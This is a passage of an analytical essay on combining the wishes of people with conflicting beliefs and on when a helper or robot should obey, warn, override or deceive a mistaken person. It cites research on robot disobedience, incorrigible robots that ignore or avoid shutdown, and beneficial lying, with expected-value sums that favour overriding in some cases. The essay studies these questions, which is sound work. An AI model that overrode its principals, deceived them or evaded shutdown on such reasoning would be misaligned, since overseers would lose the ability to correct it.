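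The weekend changed more than participants' factual beliefs. They also met opponents in person, listened to them in moderated discussions and thought about the issues for days. In Yudkowsky's terms, they had "grown up farther together" a little as well as "known more". Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, tried to separate these effects in an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a rainforest road. Most of the change in jurors' views came while they were learning about the road, before the formal discussion. This suggests that information can cause much of the change, but the study covered one small jury, and the jurors were also thinking and talking informally during that stage.

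### Corrections that leave attitudes unchanged

Many corrections change a belief without changing the attitude that seems to depend on it. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments over 11 years that tested whether this makes them more hostile to immigration. Accurate figures lowered people's estimates but barely changed their attitudes. The researchers suggest that people may overestimate the number of immigrants because they feel threatened, rather than the other way round.

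Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020, *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*) corrected claims that Donald Trump had made during the 2016 presidential campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him about as much as before.

These attitudes may still depend on factual beliefs that the experiments didn't correct. Someone may oppose immigration because of its supposed effects on wages, crime and housing, and learning the number of immigrants doesn't change those beliefs. A voter can also accept that a politician was wrong about crime and still support him for his tax policy. The experiments show that the attitude didn't depend on the corrected belief alone. To find out whether it depends on any factual beliefs, researchers would have to correct several at once.

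Conversations with AI make it more practical to correct false beliefs, because a model can respond to each person's own reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and stayed lower for at least two months. Evidence can therefore weaken even a strongly held belief, though most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Some people like Ray may be easier to correct than the Time Cube argument suggests.

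In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 American presidential election. An AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and an AI supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points. The models were less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

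These changes aren't all corrections, since the same method moved people in opposite directions. A model can select true facts that favour one side, or make false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the training and prompts that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. So a person who changes her mind after hearing many factual claims may be no better informed than before.

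Together, these studies suggest that correcting a few facts is unlikely to bring people's wishes close to agreement. Gilens's respondents changed their minds about particular policies, but the facts about immigration and about Trump's claims barely affected broader attitudes, and knowing more about the tax cut was associated with greater disagreement. The deliberative poll brought people closest together, but it did more than inform them. The studies don't show what people would want if they knew everything relevant, because no experiment has come near that. CEV requires predicting what people would want after years of learning and thought, while the participants in these studies had only a sentence in a survey, a short conversation or a weekend.

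## Combining the wishes of people who hold different beliefs

People with different beliefs can all want to do the same thing even when there is no good reason to do it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each thinks he has an 85 per cent chance of winning. Both therefore expect 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel and would rather fight than back down.

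Arthur and Hugh can't both be right, because their chances of winning have to add up to 100 per cent. Arthur gains from fighting only if his chance is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent, and Hugh gains only if Arthur's chance is below 1/6, so no single probability meets both conditions. If the chances are even, each man's expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.

Economists usually accept the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. By that principle, society should prefer the duel. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the two men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, but they don't argue that anyone should stop them.

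### Spurious unanimity

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls it *spurious unanimity* when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

Mongin gives the example of a small, poor country that could get a bridge to a rich neighbour for free. Some of its people want their traditional way of life to disappear and believe the bridge will destroy it. The rest love that way of life and believe the bridge will only add a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do and would lose its reason for wanting it if it learned the truth.

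Mongin argues that an outside observer needs a reason to favour the bridge, and that people's preference for it isn't enough by itself. The observer has to look at why people want it, and here their reasons conflict. The observer may still favour the bridge, but only by siding with one group, and the Pareto principle doesn't determine which.

Someone could reply that people are entitled to decide such things for themselves, whatever their reasons. Mongin treats this as a separate principle, about people's decisions rather than their preferences. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democracy too, but not serious enough to call democracy into question.

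Mongin also argues that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody has a false belief. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group supports it because they want the old ways gone, and they put up with helping the poor. The other group supports it because they want to help the poor, and they put up with losing the old ways. Mongin thinks this agreement should carry no weight either. That is harder to accept, because both groups know what they are getting and neither will later find out they were mistaken.

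### Why averaging beliefs and values separately fails

One way to decide for a group is to combine its members' beliefs into a group belief, combine their values into group values, and choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked whether any such procedure could meet three conditions:

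1. The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values.
2. If all the members agree on a probability, the group adopts it.
3. The group never chooses an option if every member prefers another one, given that member's own beliefs.

They proved that the only procedures that meet all three take the group's beliefs entirely from one member.

If we average the two men's beliefs about the duel, Arthur's chance of winning is 0.5. The duel is then worth −2 to each man, so the group will reject it however we weigh their values, even though both men prefer it. If the group instead adopts Arthur's belief, the duel is worth 0.1 to him and −4.1 to Hugh, so the group will choose it only if Arthur's values get more than 97.6 per cent of the weight.

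A planner may be unable to take everyone's wishes into account even when people don't commit themselves to exact probabilities. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who consider many sets of probabilities and find some more plausible than others. Suppose also that for each person there is some pair of outcomes that only that person cares about. A planner who respects every unanimous preference must then ignore at least one person, unless there is a set of probabilities that everyone considers most plausible, and this holds even if people's views are very close.

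These theorems assume that group decisions must respect spurious unanimity as well as genuine unanimity, so they don't rule out fair decisions that respect only the genuine kind. Mongin explains that the proof of his own version applies the Pareto principle to one case of each, and fails without the spurious case.

### Counting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the principle to options they call *lotteries*, whose possible outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. If Arthur and Hugh tossed a coin to decide who should apologise, and both thought the coin was fair, that would be a lottery. The duel isn't a lottery, because they disagree about how likely each outcome is. Gilboa and colleagues require that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too.

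They assume that each person, and society as a whole, maximises expected utility, and that any event can be divided into less probable ones. They then prove that the condition holds exactly when society's probabilities and utilities are both weighted sums of the individuals':

*P*_society(*E*) = Σ *v*ᵢ *P*ᵢ(*E*)  and  *u*_society(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *u*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *P*ᵢ(*E*) is person *i*'s credence in event *E*, *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the utility of outcome *x* to that person, and the belief weights *v*ᵢ add up to 1. A person's beliefs and values can have different weights. With equal weights, society gives Arthur a 0.5 chance of winning and values the duel at 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so it prefers no duel.

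The theorem leaves the choice of weights open, and unless we add further conditions, it even allows one person to have all the weight. Averaging beliefs can also throw away information, as an example from Mongin shows. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then says how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person drew a white one too. If both say 10 per cent, the average is 10 per cent too. But anyone who knows the set-up can work out from their answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

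Restricting unanimity to lotteries doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that in a three-horse race, one gambler has learned that horse 1 can't win and another has learned that horse 2 can't, and each thinks the two remaining horses have equal chances. Both give horse 3 a 50 per cent chance, so both are indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet on "horse 1 or horse 2". Society has to be indifferent too, although the gamblers know enough between them to be sure that horse 3 will win. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls this problem *complementary ignorance* and notes that combining beliefs by a geometric average, which multiplies people's credences, avoids it. Any horse that one gambler has ruled out would get a probability of zero, which leaves only horse 3.

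Having the gamblers talk to each other would be simpler. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted principle already knows enough to pool their private information. Averaging better suits disagreements that remain after people have shared what they know. Even then, agreement about beliefs can mislead if people think in ranges of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who consider the same set of probabilities possible, but whose agreement still depends on differences in both their tastes and their beliefs.

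### Testing a particular agreement

We often don't need a ranking of every option for society, only a way to tell whether one agreement is spurious. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose endorsing a deal if it meets two conditions:

1. Everyone affected prefers the deal, given their own beliefs.
2. There is at least one belief that would make all of them prefer the deal if they all held it.

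In one of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks the chance of success is 90 per cent but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks it is 30 per cent, but he will put up the $1 million for half the profit, because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on either figure, so their disagreement isn't the reason they want to trade, and the deal passes.

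The duel fails the test because no shared belief would make both men want to fight. Calling it off also fails, since neither man wants to and so it doesn't meet the first condition.

Gilboa and colleagues also prove that we can check the second condition without knowing what anyone believes. A deal meets it exactly when, however we weight the people's utilities, the deal would raise their weighted average in at least one possible state of the world. The duel fails because, with equal weights, Arthur and Hugh's average utility from it is −2 whoever wins. A regulator could assess a trade between two pension funds this way without asking what their managers expect.

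*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a bet between two economists about what a pillow was filled with. Each was 90 per cent sure he was right. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

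By their criterion, one option is better than another if total welfare is higher under every weighted average of the people's beliefs, whatever each person prefers given their own beliefs. Not dueling is better than dueling by this criterion, because the men's total utility from fighting is −4 whoever wins.

That verdict depends on adding the two men's utilities with equal weights. A version of the criterion without fixed weights rules out a choice if, under each belief, some alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody. If Arthur's chance of winning really were 0.85, he would lose 0.1 by calling off the duel. Hugh would have to offer him something worth more than that, and would gladly do so, since Hugh would lose 4.1 by fighting. So this version rules out the duel if such compensation is possible, and gives no verdict if it isn't.

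The no-betting test and the criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues can give opposite answers. Suppose Abigail and Bart can each keep 2 or put it into a joint project. In state 1 the project pays Abigail 3 and Bart nothing, in state 2 it pays Bart 3 and Abigail nothing, and in state 3 it pays them 4 each. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart of state 2, so both want to invest. The project passes the no-betting test, because if they both thought the three states equally likely, each would expect 7/3, which is more than 2. It fails the criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues, because under any average of Abigail's and Bart's actual beliefs, investing lowers their total from 4 to 3.

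Gilboa and colleagues, who devised this example, defend their test by arguing that if someone must be wrong, perhaps everyone is. This is a fair point, but allowing for that possibility makes the test too easy to pass. If we add a far-fetched state in which the duel makes both men rich and happy, a shared belief in that state would make them both want to fight, so the duel would pass too. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires care in listing the possible states.

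Brunnermeier and colleagues avoid this problem, but their criterion can't identify a mistake that everyone shares. It also can't settle cases where the answer depends on whose beliefs are right. If one of the economists had believed that the pillow was poisonous and that cutting it open would protect the public, the bet would have been worthwhile under his belief and wasteful under the other's. Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend not intervening in such cases. They also say that a planner must know that people's beliefs are distorted before using the criterion, since two people might cut up a pillow for fun.

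### Giving more weight to people whose predictions come true

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep the principle that the others restrict. They ask what an agent, such as a robot, should do when it serves several people. The agent must follow a policy that can't be made better for one person, judged by that person's own beliefs, without becoming worse for another, judged by theirs.

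In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

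An agent that gives Alice's and Bob's utilities fixed weights can't achieve this result. Critch and Russell prove that at each step the agent must instead choose the action that maximises

*w*₁ *P*₁(*o*) E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ *P*₂(*o*) E₂[*U*₂]

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights, *P*₁(*o*) and *P*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that the two people's original beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed, and E₁[*U*₁] and E₂[*U*₂] are their expected utilities by their own updated beliefs. The agent thus gives more weight to the person who predicted its observations better. If both people always give the same probabilities, the weights never change.

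Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and an event occurs that Alice had given a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.3. The ratio of their weights is now 0.9 to 0.3, or 3 to 1. The robot will now give Alice the whole cake, since 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 is more than the 20 it gets from halving it. It will do this even if the event had nothing to do with cakes. After ten such events the ratio is 59,049 to 1, and Bob's wishes hardly count.

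It is doubtful whether this is fair. Alice and Bob's agreement about the cake is itself a case of spurious unanimity. No shared belief would lead both of them to expect more than 20, because the chance of a red cake would have to be above 2/3 for Alice and below 1/3 for Bob. Their agreement lowers their total utility from 40 to 30 whatever the colour, so Brunnermeier and colleagues' criterion would favour cutting the cake in half. Critch and Russell have shown what an agent must do to satisfy the preferences people have before they find out who is right, but not that it ought to satisfy them.

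Shifting weights is easiest to justify when the parties agree to it and could otherwise act separately. Critch and Russell worry that countries will race to build separate AI systems if they can't agree to share one, and a country may be more willing to share if it expects its own predictions to come true. They also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so a party that accepts these terms is knowingly making a bet and has little reason to complain if it loses.

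But many people who hold false beliefs have made no such bet. If Bob was wrong because his school taught him badly, he still needs food as much as Alice does. His wishes could even count for less after he made an accurate forecast. If the true chance of the event was 0.3, as he said, it would still happen three times in ten, and each time the ratio would move against him.

An agent can learn from Alice's better record without caring less about Bob. If it averages Alice's and Bob's beliefs, as in Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's theorem, and updates the average by Bayes' rule, Alice's beliefs gain weight at the same rate as in Critch and Russell's formula, but the weights on Alice's and Bob's values stay fixed. The agent then relies more on Alice's predictions but still gives Bob half the cake.

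### Correcting beliefs before or after combining wishes

CEV corrects beliefs before it combines wishes, since Yudkowsky wants the AI to look for agreement between better-informed people and not between people as they are. The order can change the result:

| Case | If we combine wishes first | If we correct beliefs first |
|---|---|---|
| The duel | Both men want to fight | At most one man wants to fight |
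| The bridge | Everyone wants the bridge | At least one group loses its reason for wanting it |
| The cake | One person gets all of it | Each person gets half, given equal weights |
| Two villagers want clean water but disagree about which well is safe | They want different wells | They want the same well |

The villagers' example shows that correcting beliefs can create agreement as well as remove it. Gilboa and colleagues observe in their 2004 paper that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people disagree about how to get them. An AI that looked only for existing agreement would miss cases where people would agree if their false beliefs were corrected.

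It matters whether we correct people's beliefs before or after combining their preferences between actions, because those preferences already depend on their beliefs. If we combined only their values, as a sum with fixed weights, and then chose using true probabilities, we would get the same answer as by correcting each person's beliefs first, as long as the new information didn't change what anyone valued.

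Combining preferences first makes sense if people's agreement has authority even when it rests on a mistake, or if nobody can say who is mistaken. Those are reasonable assumptions for a contract between two companies. Correcting beliefs first assumes that the AI knows more than the people it serves and can distinguish their beliefs from their values. It also assumes that people's corrected wishes are the right ones to combine, and whether they are depends on how much the AI tells them.

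Suppose two farmers each have a one in ten chance of losing their harvest, and they agree that if only one of them loses it, the other will share. Both have true beliefs about the risk. If an AI asked what each would want knowing whose harvest would fail, the lucky farmer might refuse to share, and a good agreement would be lost. What people would want if they "knew more" could mean what they would want if they knew the true chances, or if they knew the outcome. To preserve such agreements, the AI would have to correct people's beliefs about the chances without telling them who will be lucky.

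It would also help if the extrapolated people could share what they know, as Yudkowsky intends. The two gamblers would then realise that horse 3 was going to win. But some disagreements would remain, and the AI might not know who was right. In the duel this wouldn't matter, because no single probability would make both men want to fight, so the AI could dismiss their agreement without knowing which of them was the better shot. But to decide about the bridge, it would have to predict how the bridge would affect the country.

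## Acting for someone whose belief may be false

Fred wants a diamond that he thinks is in box A, so he asks a friend for that box, but she believes the diamond is in box B. She could give him box A, tell him what she believes, open the boxes to show him, or hand him box B whatever he says. Yudkowsky also suggests letting Fred make his own mistake, so that he chooses more carefully next time. But the friend may be the one who is wrong, and if the diamond is in box A, Fred will miss out on it because she overrode him.

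### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

If a bridge might collapse but is not certain to, Mill says a bystander should warn a person about to cross it but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious or too distracted to think. Only the person crossing can judge whether his reason is worth the risk. Suppose the bridge has a one in ten chance of collapsing and his daughter is ill on the other side. The bystander may know the odds better than he does, but not how much he needs to get across. A warning corrects his belief and leaves him to weigh the risk. For the same reason, Mill would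 let the state require warning labels on poisons, but not a doctor's certificate from every buyer.

In philosophy, *paternalism* means interfering with someone against their will for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains the *soft* kind, which allows force only to find out whether the person knows what they are doing, with Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, a soft paternalist would hold him back until someone could explain the danger. If he already knew about the damage and still wanted to cross, even to kill himself, a soft paternalist would let him go, but a *hard* paternalist might still stop him.

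The encyclopedia also separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A *weak* paternalist would restrain a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. The second man's mistake, if he is making one, is about values.

*Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005) sets out and criticises Feinberg's soft paternalism, the most influential version of the view. For Feinberg, a choice is not fully voluntary if it rests on a mistake about a relevant fact. The more serious and permanent the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice has to be before others must respect it. Later regret is not enough to justify interference, so Feinberg's principle protects young people who take up smoking to look stylish, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. A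 soft paternalist could therefore override Fred because he is wrong about the boxes, but not merely because he will be sorry afterwards.

Arneson objects that a rule against hard paternalism can't be absolute, since a tiny interference, such as making drivers wear seat belts, may prevent an enormous harm. But he also thinks Feinberg is too quick to dismiss the opposite view, that we should respect even a mistaken choice if a competent adult makes it freely. Some people value acting on impulse, and their mistakes may be part of a way of life they have chosen.

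### Obey, tell or override

Mill's bystander is certain about the bridge, but helpers usually aren't certain. Suppose the diamond is worth 100 to Fred and his friend is right about the boxes with probability *r*. Making the decision for him subtracts 15, because he resents it and loses his say. Advising him subtracts 2 for time and trouble, and he follows her advice 80 per cent of the time. If he follows it, he gets the diamond with probability *r*, and otherwise with probability 1 − *r*. Advising him is therefore worth 80*r* + 20(1 − *r*) − 2, or 60*r* + 18.

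| What the friend does | Expected value | If *r* is 0.6 | If *r* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives him box A | 100(1 − *r*) | 40 | 10 |
| Tells him, then gives him the box he asks for | 60*r* + 18 | 54 | 72 |
| Gives him box B whatever he says | 100*r* − 15 | 45 | 75 |
| Opens both boxes, at a cost of 5 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Overriding Fred is better than obeying him if *r* is above 0.575, but better than telling him only if *r* is above 0.825. A friend who compared only obeying and overriding would therefore override him when *r* is between 0.575 and 0.825, even though telling him would be better.

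Suppose she thinks *r* is 0.9 when it is 0.6. She overrides Fred, which is worth 45, when telling him would have been worth 54. She expected overriding him to be worth 3 more than telling him, but it was worth 9 less. An error of this size is realistic, since the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were even more overconfident. If she allows for overconfidence and thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6, she should treat it as 0.75 and tell him. To justify overriding him, she would have to be more than 75 per cent sure that *r* is 0.9.

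Opening the boxes works even if she is wrong, so at any cost below 15 it beats the alternatives for every helper who is right at least half the time. But an overconfident helper will see little point in checking, as with the merchant's crates.

The calculation undervalues telling Fred, because it assumes that he is as likely to follow bad advice as good. He may have evidence of his own that helps him tell them apart. Suppose he follows her advice 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 40 per cent when she is wrong. Telling him is then worth 90*r* + 60(1 − *r*) − 2, or 30*r* + 58. Even if she is always right, this is more than overriding him is worth (88 against 85).

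### Friends and genies

Yudkowsky wants an AI to extrapolate people's wishes, but he warns people against doing this to each other. He thinks a helpful person should extrapolate a friend's wishes only over what he calls short distances, meaning no further than the friend would readily agree. He says people are too unreliable at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", that settles the matter. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and children.

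Yudkowsky treats a genie differently. Suppose it warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred angrily orders it to stop answering back, and the genie grants the wish. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him. He explains this only by saying that genies aren't human and need different precautions.

Higher stakes might explain the difference. If the prize is worth *S* instead of 100, overriding Fred beats telling him when *r* is above 0.5 + 32.5/*S*. Overriding him is therefore never better for a prize worth 65 or less. For one worth 1,000, *r* need only be above 0.53, so a helper barely better than a coin toss should take over. That conclusion is hard to accept, and it depends on the loss from overriding Fred staying at 15 whatever the stakes. If the loss is always 15 per cent of the stakes, the threshold for a prize worth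 1,000 rises to 0.87. Unlike Fred's friend, the genie can also refuse the wish without granting a different one, and Fred can ask again tomorrow.

### When a robot should disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that can refuse orders. At each step, a woman orders it to take an action, and it decides whether to comply. Both want what is best for her, but only she knows what that is. She usually gives the best order but sometimes makes random mistakes, and the robot learns what she wants from her orders by inverse reinforcement learning. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is how much better it does, on average, than a robot that always obeys:

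Δ = E[*R*(robot's action) − *R*(ordered action)]

Milli and colleagues consider a robot that has an accurate prior and an accurate model of the mistakes a person makes when giving it orders, and that does what is best by its current beliefs. They prove that Δ, the robot's expected advantage over one that always obeys, is never negative. The robot always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes. As it learns what she wants, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones. If she makes more mistakes, the robot eventually gains more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn what she wants.

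The result changes if the robot is wrong about what she might care about. Suppose three packets of biscuits score −1, 0 and 1 for taste, and the same for cheapness. The woman orders the middle packet because her son is allergic to nuts and it is the only one without them. A robot that considers only taste and cheapness won't bring it, because one of the other packets scores at least as well whatever weights the robot uses. It will wrongly treat her order as a mistake.

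In simulations, robots whose models left out some of what the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than those that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features in a robot's model rather than too few.

They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot uses *maximum likelihood*, which means it looks for the wants that make her orders most probable, without a prior. Such a robot should obey the first order it receives if any set of wants in its model would make that order best. The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had come first. If the answer is often no, its model is probably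 missing something, and it obeys from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. A maximum-likelihood robot also acts the same way if it is wrong about how often the woman makes mistakes.

These results don't cover a human with a lasting false belief, because the woman's mistakes are random. Fred would ask for box A every time. A robot that assumed his mistakes were random would conclude that he likes box A and keep giving it to him.

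### When the robot's own beliefs are wrong

Milli and colleagues' guarantee fails if the robot starts with a false belief and the human's orders can't correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human. Only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

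The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she says, because it expects at least 2. She loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is enough to give her a net loss on average however she plays. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the robot expects at least 2 from continuing and nothing from shutting down. But if its builders hard-code it to shut down on command, she can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys. She then gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average.

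The sign error makes this a value error, but Carey points out that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. Suppose the robot has the right reward function but thinks the −50 outcome is extremely unlikely. If it also thinks the human gives the wrong order 0.5 per cent of the time, an order to take the safe action multiplies its odds of −50 by 0.995/0.005 = 199. It should obey if its updated probability of −50 is above 1 in 52. If its initial probability was below about 1 in 10,000, it will still disobey, and if it was zero, no number of orders will change it. The robot reasons correctly from a false belief, as AIXI does with a dogmatic prior.

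A hard-coded switch works only if the robot can't avoid it. In another version of the game, the faulty robot takes a route on which nobody can switch it off. A large reward for shutting down is useless because it makes even a working robot shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly better off. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that the robot has no reason to remove.

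Carey also shows how Milli and colleagues' test can miss a false belief about the world. Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The human always orders the good one, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad one forever.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether a robot should be able to ignore a shutdown command from a human who makes mistakes. This ability is desirable only if the robot's model is right, and the robot can't always tell whether it is. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot that learns its goals from a human will accept shutdown under certain conditions, including that the human never asks for it unnecessarily and that the robot knows what she has observed. The second condition fails when she has seen a danger that the robot hasn't, which is when she most needs to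 be able to shut the robot down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can guarantee that an agent accepts correction in every environment the paper considers. It proposes separate safety goals that always take priority over the agent's task.

### Deceiving someone for their own good

A helper who can't override Fred could lie to him. Suppose his friend says she saw the diamond in box B, when she only thinks it is there, and the lie makes him switch every time. If *r* is 0.8 and lying costs no more than telling him honestly, the lie is worth 78 and honest advice 66. If he finds out and then follows her advice only half the time, her honest advice about each later choice of this kind will be worth 48 instead of 66. The loss of 18 on one such choice is more than the 12 gained by lying. But if he never finds out, lying is worth more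 than honest advice whenever *r* is above 0.5.

Kazeev and Phan argue that an AI trained only to produce good outcomes would learn to deceive people when doing so helps them. It might find, for example, that exaggerated encouragement gets people through marathon training. They regard this kind of deception as the counterpart of sycophancy, in which an AI deceives people to win their approval. They treat honesty as a constraint because, if it were just one benefit among others, a large enough gain would always outweigh it.

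Fred's case gives another reason for honesty, one that holds even if he never discovers the lie. When the friend is wrong, Fred can use his own evidence to avoid her mistake, but only if she leaves him free to do so. If he follows honest advice 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 40 per cent when she is wrong, honest advice is worth 82 when *r* is 0.8, more than the lie. The lie is better only if *r* is above about 0.86, and an overconfident friend will often think *r* is that high.

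A lie can also override someone's values. Arneson imagines exaggerating the dangers of smoking to stop Sally from taking it up. Sally might have known the true risk and decided smoking was worth it. If so, the liar gives her a false belief to make her choose by the liar's values, and she then makes a belief error by her own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Paternalism* holds that such lies are wrong in themselves but that stronger reasons could justify them. It discusses a doctor who prescribes a placebo, which distorts the patient's reasoning but may improve her health.

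An AI could follow Kazeev and Phan's constraint and still manipulate people by choosing what to emphasise and when. For example, it could steer a patient towards an operation by quoting the survival rate instead of the death rate. They count "strategically incomplete" answers as dishonest when the purpose is to win approval, but it isn't clear how an AI should tell such an answer from the careful timing the constraint allows.

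### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the company says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. It says instructions are usually the clearest sign of what someone values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two other values relevant to mistaken requests. Models should be truthful about what they know and how uncertain they are, and should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

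For Fred, these values favour telling him about box B or letting him look. Silently handing him box A would follow his words but not give him what he wants, and silently handing him box B would take away his choice. OpenAI also limits how far a model may act on its own idea of what is good. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models should follow a chain of command, consisting of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people would disagree with the result. It argues that OpenAI would otherwise be judging moral questions for everyone.

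The revised Spec also covers models that are mistaken. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should make its errors and risks visible and must not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. The article also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Unlike Carey's separate shutdown module, an instruction to accept correction works only if training has made the model follow it.

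In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Fred's request is an easy case as long as he listens, but it becomes harder if he hears the evidence, refuses to look and demands box A.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers a similar case. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid even white lies. By this standard, Claude would tell Fred that the diamond is probably in box B and, if he insisted on box A, give it to him. Yudkowsky thinks a friend should behave this way, and it is reasonable when the worst outcome is an empty box. It would not be enough for Yudkowsky's genie, because its warnings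 don't make the wish any safer to grant.
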